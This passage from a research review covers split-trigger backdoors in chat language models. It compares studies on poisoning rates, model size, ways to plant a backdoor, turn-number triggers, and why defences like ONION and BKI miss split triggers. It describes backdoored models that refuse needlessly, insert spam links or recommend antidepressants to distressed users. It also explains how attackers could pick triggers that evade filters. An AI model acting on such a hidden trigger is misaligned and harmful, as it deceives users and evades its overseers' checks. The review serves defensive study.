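| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 65% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 71% |
| Llama | 7 billion | 54% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 7 billion | 75% |

The attack also worked on every other model, including one from 2025, but none came near the 93% and 94% on Vicuna. The gap is surprising because Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama.

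The results may differ partly because of the scoring. Chen, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether a reply contained harmful content, with a reminder that some output is educational. They showed it the reply without the question, and a short answer can look innocent that way. Hao and colleagues scored whether the model answered a malicious question. The training settings also differed, and Chen, Sun and colleagues do not say which of the two topic pairs produced each figure.

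The other attacks in the same rerun are a fairer comparison because the same judge scored them. AutoPoison and Virtual Prompt Injection, both designed for single prompts, succeeded in 31% and 39% of tests on average across the five models, while the split trigger averaged 61%. The lower figures therefore do not suggest that splitting the trigger makes an attack especially fragile, although the comparison is limited because the three attacks teach the model different things.

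The rerun doesn't show whether the backdoor responds only to the full trigger, because Chen, Sun and colleagues report no success rates for partial triggers or for models without the backdoor. The 38% success rate on Llama-2 could mean that the model learned the rule badly, or that it learned a different rule, such as answering some harmful questions whatever came before them. GPT-4o rated 95% of Llama-2's ordinary replies as good, but that doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

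### Are larger models more vulnerable?

The two studies of true split triggers differ on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hao and colleagues found that, with two harmful topics, the backdoor's success rate rose from 76% on their 1.1-billion-parameter model to 94% on their 7-billion-parameter model. They suggest that larger models memorise the pattern more easily, and they expect the danger to grow with the size of future models. Tong and colleagues found that Mistral-7B learned the backdoor at a 5% poisoning rate, whereas Llama-3-8B needed around 20% for similar performance. They suggest that smaller models learn backdoors, like other shortcuts, more readily.

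Neither study isolates the effect of model size, because its two models also differ in other ways. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B come from different companies, which trained them on different text and gave them different vocabularies, so even the same rare word may be split into different tokens. The two models differ by only about one billion parameters, which is a weak explanation for a difference as large as 99% versus 75%.

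Hao and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes, with one model more than six times as large as the other. But the two models, TinyLlama and Vicuna, also have different origins, and their backdoor training differed. Vicuna's batches were half the size of TinyLlama's over the same number of passes through the data, so Vicuna received twice as many updates. That alone might have made it learn the backdoor more reliably. The gap between the models was 18 points when both topics were harmful, which is too large to be sampling error, but only 7 points (from 86% to 93%) when the first topic was harmless, which could be sampling error because the margin of error is about 8 points.

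Results in the paper's appendix weaken the claim further. When both topics were in a single message, the success rate was 80% at 1.1 billion parameters and 81% at 7 billion. Size may matter only when a model has to connect separate turns, but it is just as possible that the difference in the main experiment had little to do with size.

In the rerun, success rates varied for reasons other than the models' nominal size. The three models with 7 billion parameters had rates of 38%, 54% and 75%. That 37-point spread is twice the largest gap that Hao and colleagues attribute to size.

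A better experiment would use several sizes from one family, with the same poisoned data, the same number of updates and repeated training runs. The composite attack of Huang and colleagues came closer to this. It needed more altered data on larger LLaMA models, which agrees with the direction that Tong and colleagues report, but those models read both keys at once instead of in separate turns. Chen, Sun and colleagues later ran the same attack on Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It succeeded in 100% of tests on both, so the results could not show any difference between the two sizes.

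Model size could also affect success and selectivity differently. A large model might need more examples before it produces the payload, but then follow the AND rule more exactly. These four models show no sign of such a trade-off, since Vicuna did better than TinyLlama on both measures and Llama-3-8B mostly did worse than Mistral-7B on both. However, four models are too few to rule it out.

### More than two parts

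In the abstract by Tong and colleagues, "with 3 triggers" means three kinds of cue, not triggers with three parts. Hao and colleagues define their attack for any number of parts but leave anything beyond two to future work. Chen, Sun and colleagues used the same two-topic design in their rerun.

Chen and colleagues varied the number of messages that contained a cue from one to five, but the cue was always a semicolon. The attack succeeded more often when more messages in the training dialogues contained the cue. When only the first message had it, seven sentences before the payload, the attack still worked in about 60% of tests. When the first two messages had it, the nearest cue was five sentences before the payload and the attack worked in about 70%. Small models can evidently link a payload to a cue much earlier in the conversation. But because the cue was the same each time, the experiment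 does not test whether a model can keep track of three or more different conditions and wait for the last.

The results for Llama-3-8B suggest that models could have difficulty ignoring partial versions of a three-part trigger. Llama-3-8B often failed to ignore the two partial versions of a two-part trigger, and a three-part trigger has six. The three that contain two cues may be the hardest to tell apart from the full trigger.

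## Who could plant such a backdoor, and who would set it off?

A split trigger needs somebody to plant it during training and somebody to supply its parts in a later conversation. The attacker can plant it through the training data, the training code, or a finished model that other people download.

| Way in | What the attacker must control | What the victim could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing poisoned conversations | some of the training conversations, including the replies | all the training data and the finished model |
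| Publishing a tampered model | the whole training process, and a release that others adopt | the finished model, but not the data behind it |
| Compromising the training code | the part of the code that computes the loss | the code and the finished model; the stored data are clean |

### Three ways in

Contributing conversations to the training data takes the least access of any way to plant a backdoor. Tong and colleagues imagine an attacker who works as a paid crowdworker or posts dialogues on a forum that a developer later scrapes. Chen and colleagues assume a similar attacker, who doesn't need to know the model's architecture or system prompt. But the attacker has to write the replies as well as the user's messages, because the payload is in a reply. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) describes a setting in which this is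 easy. A developer collects counselling conversations, and two contributors collude, one as the client and the other as the counsellor. They can't alter anyone else's conversations or decide which conversations the developer keeps.

The experiments assume more favorable conditions for the attacker. Tong and colleagues assume complete control over how the dataset is made, including the poisoning rate, and Xia and colleagues count only the poisoned conversations that the developer has already accepted. A real contributor would not know how many the developer would accept. With a split trigger, the developer would also have to accept enough of the counterexamples that contain only part of the trigger.

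The developer can at least search the data. Tong's poisoned conversations would be fairly easy to find, since thousands of them contain the same refusal, word for word. The developer could find them by counting duplicate replies, without knowing anything about the trigger. Xia and colleagues hid their payload better by working a short passage into a genuine reply, and the data filters they tested kept nearly all of the poisoned dialogues.

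Hao and colleagues consider an attacker who publishes a tampered model. Few organisations can afford to train a large model, so many adopt one from a third party. This attacker controls all the training data and can retrain until the backdoor works. Hao and colleagues included 10,000 conversations about other harmful topics with safe replies in the training data, so that the model would pass a buyer's safety checks. The buyer can test the model and examine its parameters but never sees the conversations used to train the backdoor. The attacker's main difficulty is persuading anyone to use the model.

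An insider, a contractor or a software supplier could compromise the training code. Lu and colleagues planted their turn-number backdoor this way. Their altered code swaps in the planted reply when computing the loss, and leaves the stored conversations, the original parameters and the architecture unchanged. A developer who checks every training conversation will therefore find nothing wrong, and has to review the code or test the finished model.

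### How much poison is needed?

The split-trigger studies used poisoning rates of 1% to 20%. Whether an outsider could contribute that much depends partly on the size of the training set. At 5%, Tong and colleagues altered about 5,000 conversations, while Zhang and colleagues, who trained on only 1,000 examples, needed 50 poisoned examples and 50 matched counterexamples. That was enough to make Mistral-7B answer harmful requests in every test in which the trigger appeared.

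A low poisoning rate can also be misleading. Xia and colleagues report poisoning less than 0.6% of their data, but that is a percentage of turns, and they altered only one reply in each poisoned dialogue. Their 500 poisoned dialogues made up about 10% of the dialogues in one dataset and 17% in the other.

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the proportion of training data that is poisoned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, larger models were trained on proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a fixed string was followed by gibberish.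 The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the string, even though those documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, which is the stage that the split-trigger studies attacked. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these results:

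attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b)

where n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. The success rate stays the same as long as 0.9^b × ln(n/2) does. When n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, ln(n/2) rises from 6.2 to 10.8, and about five more poisoned examples are enough to offset that. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, but the weak effect of dataset size is plain from the measurements themselves.

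The percentages in the split-trigger studies are therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to attack a larger dataset. Chen and colleagues and Tong and colleagues changed the poisoning rate while keeping the dataset the same size, so a higher rate always meant more poisoned conversations. Hao and colleagues came closer to separating the two in an experiment with TinyLlama, where they kept 2,000 fully triggered conversations and added clean ones until the poisoning rate had fallen from about 14% to 5%. Attack success, which they measured only after further safety training, was generally higher with more clean data. This fits the idea that the number of poisoned conversations matters more than the rate, but 2,000 is far above 250.

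Nobody has shown that 250 examples would be enough for a split trigger. Souly and colleagues used a single trigger, so the model did not have to learn to ignore part of a trigger appearing alone. In one of their fine-tuning tests, Llama-3.1-8B needed only 100 poisoned examples. It then complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger, refused all those without it, and refused 93% of those with a similar-looking one. But the closely related Llama-3-8B still refused many ordinary questions after training on thousands of conversations with both of Tong's rare words. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show how many more examples a split trigger needs, but they give no reason to assume that it needs no more than a single one.

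The result for 250 documents also comes from models that had not yet been fine-tuned, and Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic safety training. In its summary of the study, Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviour, such as bypassing safeguards. It also argues that an attacker's main problem was always getting any examples into the training data, rather than the number of examples, because someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make the page longer.

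### Who supplies the parts?

If the attacker is also the user, the most sensible payload is compliance with harmful requests, because the attacker wants the answer. The attacks by Hao and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues fit this case, since the last message in both is a harmful question that an innocent user would have little reason to ask.

Chen and colleagues describe another motive. Their attacker poisons a company's chatbot and then types the triggers to collect evidence that it breaks its own rules. A spam link could serve as such evidence, but they also say the link is meant to deceive users, which requires someone other than the attacker to type the triggers. Users could do this by accident, since "haha" and "??" are common in chats. Chen and colleagues also put poisoned chatbots on the messaging service Telegram, but they held the conversations themselves, so the demonstration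 doesn't show how often other people would have received the link.

Needless refusals, spam links and slanted advice mostly harm the person who receives them, so an attacker who chooses one of these payloads usually needs an innocent user to supply the trigger. The clearest example is the counselling experiment of Xia and colleagues, although its trigger was a single phrase, the Chinese for "extremely desperate". The poisoned model was meant to respond by recommending a specific antidepressant. With 100 poisoned dialogues, the attack succeeded in 8% to 19% of tests, depending on the model and dataset, and with 500 it succeeded in 82% to 92%. A reply counted as a success only if both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 judged that it named a drug. Models trained on clean data produced no such replies in these tests.

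Another version spread the payload over three replies. The model first comforted the user, then brought up treatment, and finally named a drug. With 500 poisoned dialogues, it completed all three steps in 57% to 66% of tests.

Innocent users would set off a split trigger only if they supplied every part, and how often that happens depends on the words. Zhang and colleagues counted the turns containing particular words in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and found "penguin" in 887 turns per million and "enzyme" in 2,068. If the words occurred independently, "penguin" in one turn and "enzyme" in the next would appear in only about two of every million pairs of consecutive turns, so a spammer using that trigger would reach almost nobody.

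Common words give a different result. "Explain" appears in 5.3% of turns and "python" in 3.9%, so by the same calculation the pair would occur about 2,100 times per million, close to the rate for "inflation" alone (roughly 2,500). The calculation treats the words as independent, but people who mention Python probably ask for explanations more often than most. Still, it shows how an attacker could combine two everyday words into a trigger that is uncommon but not extremely rare.

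An attacker can also choose trigger parts that are likely to appear together when the payload is useful. In the travel example, the backdoor could activate only after a user has mentioned a lighthouse in one message and asked for a hotel in a later one, so the recommendation would look like an ordinary answer. Tong and colleagues suggest that such triggers could serve targeted bias, disinformation or defamation. The trigger names they used, John and Jeff, would mostly be set off by people who paste in transcripts, which might suit someone who wants to make a rival's assistant look unreliable.

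### Why not use something simpler?

Someone with enough access to plant a split trigger usually has easier options. A person who wants harmful answers can try a jailbreak, or fine-tune an open model to stop refusing and use it privately. A backdoor would be more useful to them in a hosted model that is better than any open one, but that model's training data and code are also harder to reach. An attacker who still wants a backdoor could use a single cue, which needs fewer counterexamples and worked about as well as a pair on TinyLlama.

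Tong and colleagues reply that a more complex trigger is less likely to go off by accident while the victim is testing the model. This is true compared with a common word, but an attacker can also avoid accidents by using a single nonsense string that nobody would type by chance. A badly learned split trigger, like several of those on Llama-3-8B, may go off by accident more often than either.

Hao and colleagues reply that a split trigger is harder to find because each message looks natural. Users would rarely type a nonsense string by accident, but it stands out in training data and conversation logs. A common word blends in, but it would set off the payload constantly. Splitting the trigger lets the attacker use ordinary words in a rare combination, provided the model learns to ignore partial triggers.

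Hiding the trigger by splitting it across turns matters most to someone who contributes data that others will inspect, or who expects the operator to monitor conversations. It matters less to someone who publishes a tampered model, because the victims never see the training data. In either case, splitting hides only the trigger, so a reviewer may still notice thousands of identical refusals or a set of harmful answers.

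### Has it happened?

None of the studies that developed split triggers reports finding one in a deployed model. Chen and colleagues, Hao and colleagues, and Tong and colleagues all tested models they had poisoned themselves.

The real events these researchers cite are not examples of backdoor attacks. Chen and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot built on Twitter data, which the company withdrew in 2016 after it produced offensive messages. Tay shows what bad data can do, but its behaviour did not depend on a secret trigger. Xia and colleagues cite a lawsuit from October 2026, which alleges that ChatGPT guided a patient with epilepsy to stop taking prescribed medication and to hide this from her doctors. They use it to illustrate the harm a long conversation can do, and do not suggest that anyone planted the advice.

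No case has been reported, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A user who got a needless refusal or a poor recommendation would probably take it for an ordinary mistake, and would have no reason to connect it with something they typed several messages earlier.

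## Why do defences that check one message at a time miss it?

Most older defences against text backdoors are designed for models that read one input and give one answer. Some look for a word that seems out of place, and others for a word with an unusually strong effect on the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input that produces the payload, and a moderation filter looks for messages that break the rules. A split trigger gets past some of these defences because no single message contains the whole trigger, and past others only because its parts look ordinary.

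### Words that look out of place

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, started from the observation that almost all text backdoors of the time relied on inserting a word or sentence unrelated to its surroundings. Such a word makes the text less fluent, so deleting it should lower the perplexity. Their filter, also called ONION, deletes each word in turn and gives it a suspicion score:

f_i = p_0 − p_i

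Here p_0 is the perplexity of the full sentence and p_i is its perplexity without word i. ONION removes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the remaining text to the model. It computes the perplexities with GPT-2, a small language model, so the defender doesn't need the suspect model's training data or access to its internals.

In one film review, ONION gave the meaningless trigger word "mn" a score of 149. Ordinary words can also score highly. "Soccer" scored 86.90 in one review, slightly more than the 86.88 for the trigger "mb" in another. In a test on film reviews, ONION removed about 76% of the trigger words. The attack succeeded 18% of the time when ONION removed the trigger word and every time it stayed in.

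Tong and colleagues tested ONION and a second filter, BKI, on their split triggers. The table gives the attack success rates (%) at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%.

| Model and trigger | No defence | ONION | BKI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, rare words | 99 / 96 / 99 | 2 / 1 / 2 | 99 / 96 / 99 |
| Mistral-7B, names | 98 / 96 / 85 | 55 / 55 / 50 | 99 / 98 / 90 |
| Mistral-7B, optimised strings | 94 / 100 / 79 | 12 / 2 / 0 | 94 / 100 / 79 |
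| Llama-3-8B, rare words | 75 / 89 / 100 | 71 / 25 / 7 | 75 / 95 / 99 |
| Llama-3-8B, names | 63 / 72 / 90 | 55 / 46 / 51 | 63 / 70 / 85 |
| Llama-3-8B, optimised strings | 65 / 85 / 83 | 31 / 27 / 28 | 64 / 85 / 84 |

On Mistral-7B, ONION almost eliminated the attack when the triggers were rare words, but left about half of it intact when they were names. Both kinds of trigger were split across two messages, so splitting can't explain the difference. The names survived because GPT-2 scores a message that begins with "John:" as natural text, which is why Tong and colleagues chose them.

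Splitting a trigger makes it easier for ONION to block, because ONION has to remove only one of the parts. If it removes each part with probability r, and the two removals are independent, both parts survive with probability (1 − r)². Qi and colleagues measured a removal rate of 76%, at which a single trigger word would survive 24% of the time and a pair only 6%. For the names at a 5% poisoning rate, ONION reduced attack success from 98% to 55%, which would correspond to removing each name about a quarter of the time. This is a rough estimate, since the two removals are unlikely to be fully independent.

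ONION has the same weakness with triggers in a single input. When Qi and colleagues used a fixed, grammatical sentence as the trigger in film reviews, ONION lowered the attack's success rate against one model from 100% to only 76%, compared with 100% to 40% for rare words. They acknowledge that it struggles against triggers that fit their context or consist of a grammatical pattern. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) reports that ONION missed far more triggers than it found when the altered sentences kept their normal structure. According to *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024), ONION was not meant to handle grammatical triggers, since it removes abnormal words.

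ONION probably found the rare words on Llama-3-8B too, despite the 71% result. Its scores come from GPT-2, so they don't depend on which chat model it is protecting, and it made the same words almost harmless on Mistral-7B. This version of Llama-3-8B already refused in 36% of conversations without any trigger. It may have refused more often when ONION also deleted ordinary words and left broken sentences, though Tong and colleagues did not test this.

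ONION also can't remove a trigger that isn't in the user's words. Lu and colleagues use the turn number as a trigger, and Zhang and colleagues use the model's own earlier reply.

### Words that change the model's internal state

BKI, short for Backdoor Keyword Identification, looks for influential words instead of odd ones. Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, designed it for an older kind of network, the LSTM, which reads a text word by word and updates an internal state after each word. The state is a list of numbers. BKI measures how much each word changes the state when the model reads it, and how much the final state changes if the word is deleted from the text:

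f(w_i) = ‖h_i − h_(i−1)‖ + ‖h_l − h′_l‖

Here h_i is the state after word i, h_l is the final state for the whole text, and h′_l is the final state without word i. The bars mean the largest change in any one number in the list.

Ordinary texts also contain influential words, so a high score doesn't prove that a word is a trigger. BKI therefore collects the highest-scoring words from every training example and compares them across the dataset. A trigger word should have a high average score and appear among the top words of many examples with the same label. BKI picks the most suspicious word and discards every example that has it among its top words. The developer then trains a new model on the rest.

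Chen and Dai tested BKI on triggers made of common expressions, which ONION would not flag as odd. When the trigger was "time flies like an arrow", for example, BKI gave high scores to "flies" and "arrow". Across their tests, BKI removed at least 91% of the poisoned examples.

In 18 tests against split triggers by Tong and colleagues, BKI never lowered the attack success rate by more than about 4 percentage points, and in six of them the rate was slightly higher with BKI than without it. They explain that the individual words of a split trigger have no significant effect on the output and only the combination does. This is true when a part appears alone, but not when the whole trigger is present.

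### What a removal test should find

Let a equal 1 if John is in the conversation history and 0 if he isn't, and let b do the same for Jeff. The backdoor is active when

g = a × b

equals 1. If John is present, deleting him changes g from b to 0, so the size of the change is b. John's effect is therefore 0 if Jeff is absent and 1 if Jeff is present, and the same holds for Jeff with the roles exchanged.

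The partial-trigger results of Tong and colleagues allow a check of this argument, because a conversation with only one name is what remains after someone deletes the other. These are the refusal rates of Mistral-7B at a 5% poisoning rate:

| Name deleted | Other name present? | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | yes | 97.58% | 0.78% |
| Jeff | yes | 97.58% | 10.99% |
| John | no | 10.99% | 0.04% |
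| Jeff | no | 0.78% | 0.04% |

Deleting Jeff's name makes almost no difference when someone examines his message by itself. In the complete conversation, the same deletion lowers the refusal rate by 87 points, and deleting John's name lowers it by 97.

After an unexpected refusal, a defender could delete one word at a time from anywhere in the history and have the model answer the newest message again. The model would still refuse after most deletions, but deleting either of the trigger's two names would usually restore the normal answer. The defender should therefore be able to find both names without knowing either beforehand.

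How Tong and colleagues applied BKI determines whether it failed because of its scope or its principle. They describe it as measuring the influence of each word in a single message. They say that they adapted the code to conversations with several turns, but not whether the model's input included the earlier messages when BKI scored the latest one. If it didn't, the model never received the complete trigger, and no word could have had the effect that BKI is meant to detect.

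Tong and colleagues also ran BKI at a different stage from the one it was designed for. Their code came from the OpenBackdoor toolkit, whose defence documentation, *Defender*, describes BKI as taking a poisoned training set and returning a filtered one. They applied it to test conversations instead, because filtering the training data took too long. A single test conversation doesn't provide the statistics that BKI uses to separate a trigger from ordinary influential words. Qi and colleagues had already written that BKI cannot work on a model that someone else has already trained.

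The best explanation for the failure is therefore that BKI examined too little of the conversation and had too few conversations to compare. The principle of deleting a word and measuring the effect still applies to a split trigger, and Chen and Dai's original method deletes each word in turn from the whole text. Tong and colleagues leave open whether BKI would work on their training data. It might do well, since thousands of poisoned conversations contain the same two influential names, but somebody would first have to adapt it to chat replies, which don't have the fixed labels that BKI uses to group examples.

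### When deleting one word is not enough

*Probe before You Talk* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors in models that outsiders can only query, states that a word-deletion test works only for one-word triggers. The test does fail on a longer trigger with spare parts. If a model responds to any three words of a five-word phrase, deleting one of the five changes nothing. But the test can work on a strict AND, where every part is necessary, because deleting any part disables the trigger.

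Real models fall between these cases. One version of Llama-3-8B refused in 60% of conversations that contained only the second rare word, so deleting the first word would often not stop the refusal. The test works best on backdoors that follow the AND rule most exactly, which ordinary users are also least likely to set off by accident.

Topics are harder to delete than individual words. In the attack by Hao and colleagues, a question about banking may contain several words that identify the topic, and the model could still recognise it after a defender deletes any one of them. The defender could delete whole messages instead, but this would also change replies in normal conversations, because the right answer to a question like "What should I do next?" depends on what the user asked before.

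### Two removal tests that found almost nothing

Chen and colleagues' results seem to count against removal tests. They tried two kinds of filter on the small chatbot they had trained to produce a spam link. Both filters score a word by how much deleting it changes either the model's output, measured by edit distance or similarity of meaning, or the perplexity of the input. The sentence-level filter deletes words from each sentence in a conversation and flags the word with the highest score. The corpus-level filter averages each word's scores over a whole collection of conversations.

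For the attack with a cue in every user message, the sentence-level filter identified the trigger in at most 5.95% of cases, and the corpus-level filter in less than 0.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that their attacks are robust against these defences.

However, the sentence-level filter did even worse when the cue appeared in only one message, with a best result of 1.98%, and the corpus-level filter again stayed below 0.5%. So these experiments don't suggest that spreading the cue over several turns made it much harder to find. Interjections and punctuation marks rarely look out of place in a chat. In the multi-turn version, deleting one copy of the repeated cue also left the others in place to produce the link.

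The percentages may also make the filters look worse than they were. Half of the test conversations contained no trigger, but Chen and colleagues set the sentence-level filter to flag a word in every conversation. The filter's success and error rates add up to about 100% in nearly every test, which suggests that both are shares of all the flagged words. If so, a perfect filter would have scored about 50%, and 5.95% would mean that this one found the trigger in roughly one poisoned conversation in eight, which is still poor.

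A more general difficulty is that a chatbot's replies vary for harmless reasons. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, the paper by Sun, Li and colleagues that introduced the two filters, gives an example. A dialogue model answered "David" when asked "what 's your name?" but "John" when asked "what is your name?" A filter that looks for large changes in meaning would treat this rewording as evidence of a backdoor.

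Their solution is to ask how well each reply fits the message it answers. They train a second model to estimate p(x|y), the probability of a message x given the reply y, and compute

score = |log p(x|y) − log p(x′|y′)| / length of x

where x′ is the altered message and y′ is the new reply. "David" and "John" are equally good answers to a question about a name, so the score stays low. An insult or a spam link fits the question badly, so the score rises when an edit removes the trigger and the model gives a sensible answer again.

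Sun and colleagues tested this on film-subtitle dialogues in which the attack had no inserted trigger word. The method detected 93% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of clean inputs, while deleting words and comparing the replies' meanings detected 68% and wrongly flagged 34%. They did not test split triggers, but the same score could help a removal test over a whole conversation show whether the payload disappeared or only the wording changed. A needless refusal would probably be easy to detect, but a slanted hotel recommendation would be harder because it fits the question about as well as an honest one.

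### The cost of checking every word

Suppose a conversation contains ten user messages of 50 words each. With one model pass per deleted word, a removal test over the whole history takes

10 × 50 = 500 passes

plus one for the unaltered conversation. Testing each message alone also requires 500 deletions. The difference is that each pass now covers about 500 words instead of 50, even without counting the model's replies, so the model has to process about 250,000 words instead of 25,000.

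A defender who repeated the test after every user message would need 50 passes the first time, 100 the second, and so on up to 500, for a total of 2,750.

In their abstract, Tong and colleagues write that the cost of ONION and BKI grows exponentially with the length of the input. Their own formula for filtering a training set gives a different answer:

number of passes ∝ N × U × M

where N is the number of conversations, U the average number of user messages in each, and M the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) per message. This is linear in each factor, so doubling the length of the messages doubles the number of passes. Each pass also takes longer on a longer text, which makes the total work grow at least with the square of the length, but that is still far slower than exponential growth. The cost would become exponential if the defender tried every possible combination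 of deletions, about 2^500 in this example. A strict AND doesn't require that, since deleting any one part is enough.

Filtering a whole training set can still take a lot of computation. At 500 passes per conversation, 100,000 conversations would require 50 million passes. Tong and colleagues report that filtering took up to 80 hours with their graphics processors fully in use. They estimate that this is about six times as long as fine-tuning, but the training times they list, 4 hours for Mistral-7B and 8 for Llama-3-8B, put it at ten to twenty times as long. This was too much for their experiments, but they acknowledge that a defender with more computing power could do it.

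Running 500 passes is much more manageable for a single suspicious reply, and a defender could often use fewer. They could first delete each of the ten messages in turn, then test individual words only in the messages whose deletion changed the reply. If two messages mattered, this would take 10 + 2 × 50 = 110 passes. Follow-up questions would add some false leads, because their answers legitimately depend on earlier messages.

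### Searching for an input that produces the payload

A removal test requires a conversation in which the backdoor has already been triggered. Trigger inversion is meant to work without one, by searching for an input that makes the model produce the payload. For a classifier of street signs, the only possible targets are the classes, so the defender can take each in turn and search for a small pattern that makes the model assign almost any picture to it.

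A chat model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce 32,000^20, or about 10^90, different sequences of 20 tokens. Tong and colleagues argue that trigger inversion is inapplicable because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, but they did not test any inversion method. Their argument is strongest when the defender has no idea what the payload might be. A defender who suspects needless refusals can search for inputs that produce a refusal, without considering every possible sentence. Tong and colleagues found their own optimised strings with a computer search over two messages, using a refusal they had chosen in advance, so having two messages does not by itself make a search impossible.

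Splitting the trigger makes it harder to search for. If a defender varies only one message while the other part of the trigger is missing, a well-learned backdoor gives almost no sign that a candidate is close. With 10,000 candidate words, the defender might have to try up to 100 million ordered pairs instead of 10,000 single words.

If a model learned the AND rule badly, these defences could find the trigger more easily. For the version of Llama-3-8B that often refused after the second rare word alone, a search through single words could find that word first, then keep it in place while looking for the other. This would require testing at most about 20,000 candidates, each in several conversations because the model also refuses some ordinary questions.

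### Judging each message for harm

A moderation filter is a classifier that decides whether a message breaks the provider's rules, for example by asking for help with a crime. It would pass the messages that begin with John and Jeff whether it read each one alone or the whole conversation, because two names and two questions about learning Spanish break no rule, and neither does the model's refusal to answer. Reading the whole conversation would help only if the filter also checked whether the refusal made sense.

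Splitting the trigger does not hide a harmful payload. In the attack by Hao and colleagues, the last message is itself a harmful question, so a filter that blocks it stops the attack without checking whether banking came up earlier. The filter may let the question through if the provider expects the model to refuse or answer safely, because many people have legitimate reasons to ask about crime. The backdoor then makes the model answer unsafely. A second filter that checks the model's replies could still catch the unsafe answer, regardless of what triggered it.

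Neither Tong and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested a moderation filter, so there are no detection rates to compare with those for ONION and BKI. Whether a filter caught the attack would probably depend more on the payload than on the trigger. A filter might recognise a spam link from its address, but a recommendation for a real hotel would look harmless even to someone who read the entire conversation.

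## Can the trigger be something other than the user's words?

The first split triggers were words or topics in the user's messages. In 2026, researchers also turned the model's own replies, the labels of the chat template, and the length of the conversation history each into a trigger. These triggers don't require the user to type anything unusual.

### The number of turns

Chat models don't receive a turn number, but they can infer it from the labels and separators of the chat template. Lu and colleagues trained four open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to reply normally for eight turns and to give a fixed sentence from the ninth turn onwards. The trigger function g then depends only on the turn i:

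g(h_i) = 1 if i ≥ 9, and 0 otherwise

In test conversations of up to 15 turns, the models gave the fixed sentence in 98.10% of the turns from the ninth onwards and behaved normally in 99.96% of the earlier ones. The lowest success rate was 96.04%, for Llama-2. When the researchers trained one model without normal replies in the early turns and without a penalty for giving the fixed sentence too soon, it behaved normally in only 5.61% of the early turns.

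This trigger suits an attacker who relies on innocent users, because anyone who talks to the assistant for long enough will set it off. It also makes the backdoor easy to find, because a tester needs only one nine-turn conversation and doesn't have to guess any words. If the payload is an odd sentence, users of a popular assistant would probably report it within hours. But Lu and colleagues point out that long test conversations cost more, so a tester with a fixed budget can cover fewer cases, and an attacker can choose a turn that most tests never reach.

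They also tested a less conspicuous payload, in which the model answers in a single sentence from the ninth turn onwards. In one example, an unaltered model described an advertised flat in detail, while the backdoored model left out the bedrooms and bathrooms. GPT-4, scoring answers out of 10, rated the backdoored models 1.9 to 3.3 points lower than the unaltered ones in the affected turns, and at most 0.4 points lower in the others. A user who got such a short reply would probably just ask for more detail.

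A conversation usually contains more text by its later turns, so the models might have learned to react to its length instead of the number of turns. To separate the two, the researchers varied the length of the earlier messages for one model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Turn | Average input length (tokens) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,842 | payload in 96.9% of tests |
| 9 | 2,975 | payload in 98.6% |
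| 9 | 3,885 | payload in 97.0% |
| 8 | 3,842 | normal behaviour in 99.84% |

The model behaved normally on the eighth-turn inputs, even though they were more than twice as long as the shortest ninth-turn inputs. It had evidently learned to track turns rather than input length, though the test covers only one of the four models.

The backdoor also worked on two dialogue datasets that the researchers had not used in training. Its average success rate fell to 91.73%, and the rate of normal behaviour in the other turns fell to 98.95%. False activations therefore rose from 0.04% to 1.05% of those turns, about 26 times as many. An attacker who tested the backdoor only on conversations like those in the training data would underestimate how often it activates early.

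Lu and colleagues then required both a turn number of nine or more and the rare word "cf" in the newest message. The models produced the payload in 96% to 99% of turns that met both conditions and behaved normally in at least 99.98% of the others. The researchers tested each condition alone but reported only one combined rate for all turns without the full trigger. Because that rate is so high, neither condition alone can have set off the payload often, unless turns that met only that condition were very rare in the tests.

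The extra word helps the attacker because a curious tester can now reach the ninth turn without seeing anything odd. But it also gives the defender a word to find, and ONION was built to remove words like "cf". The researchers report no defence results for this combined trigger.

### Hiding the turn number from the model

For the turn number alone, they report results with several defences. The table gives the attack success rates (%).

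| Defence | Llama-2 | Qwen3 | Mistral | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 95 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Translating user messages into another language and back | 95 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Further fine-tuning | 96 | 95 | 71 | 97 |
| Storing the parameters less precisely | 98 | 89 | 99 | 87 |
| Renaming the role labels | 86 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Rewriting the chat format in 60% of samples | 39 | 39 | 40 | 46 |

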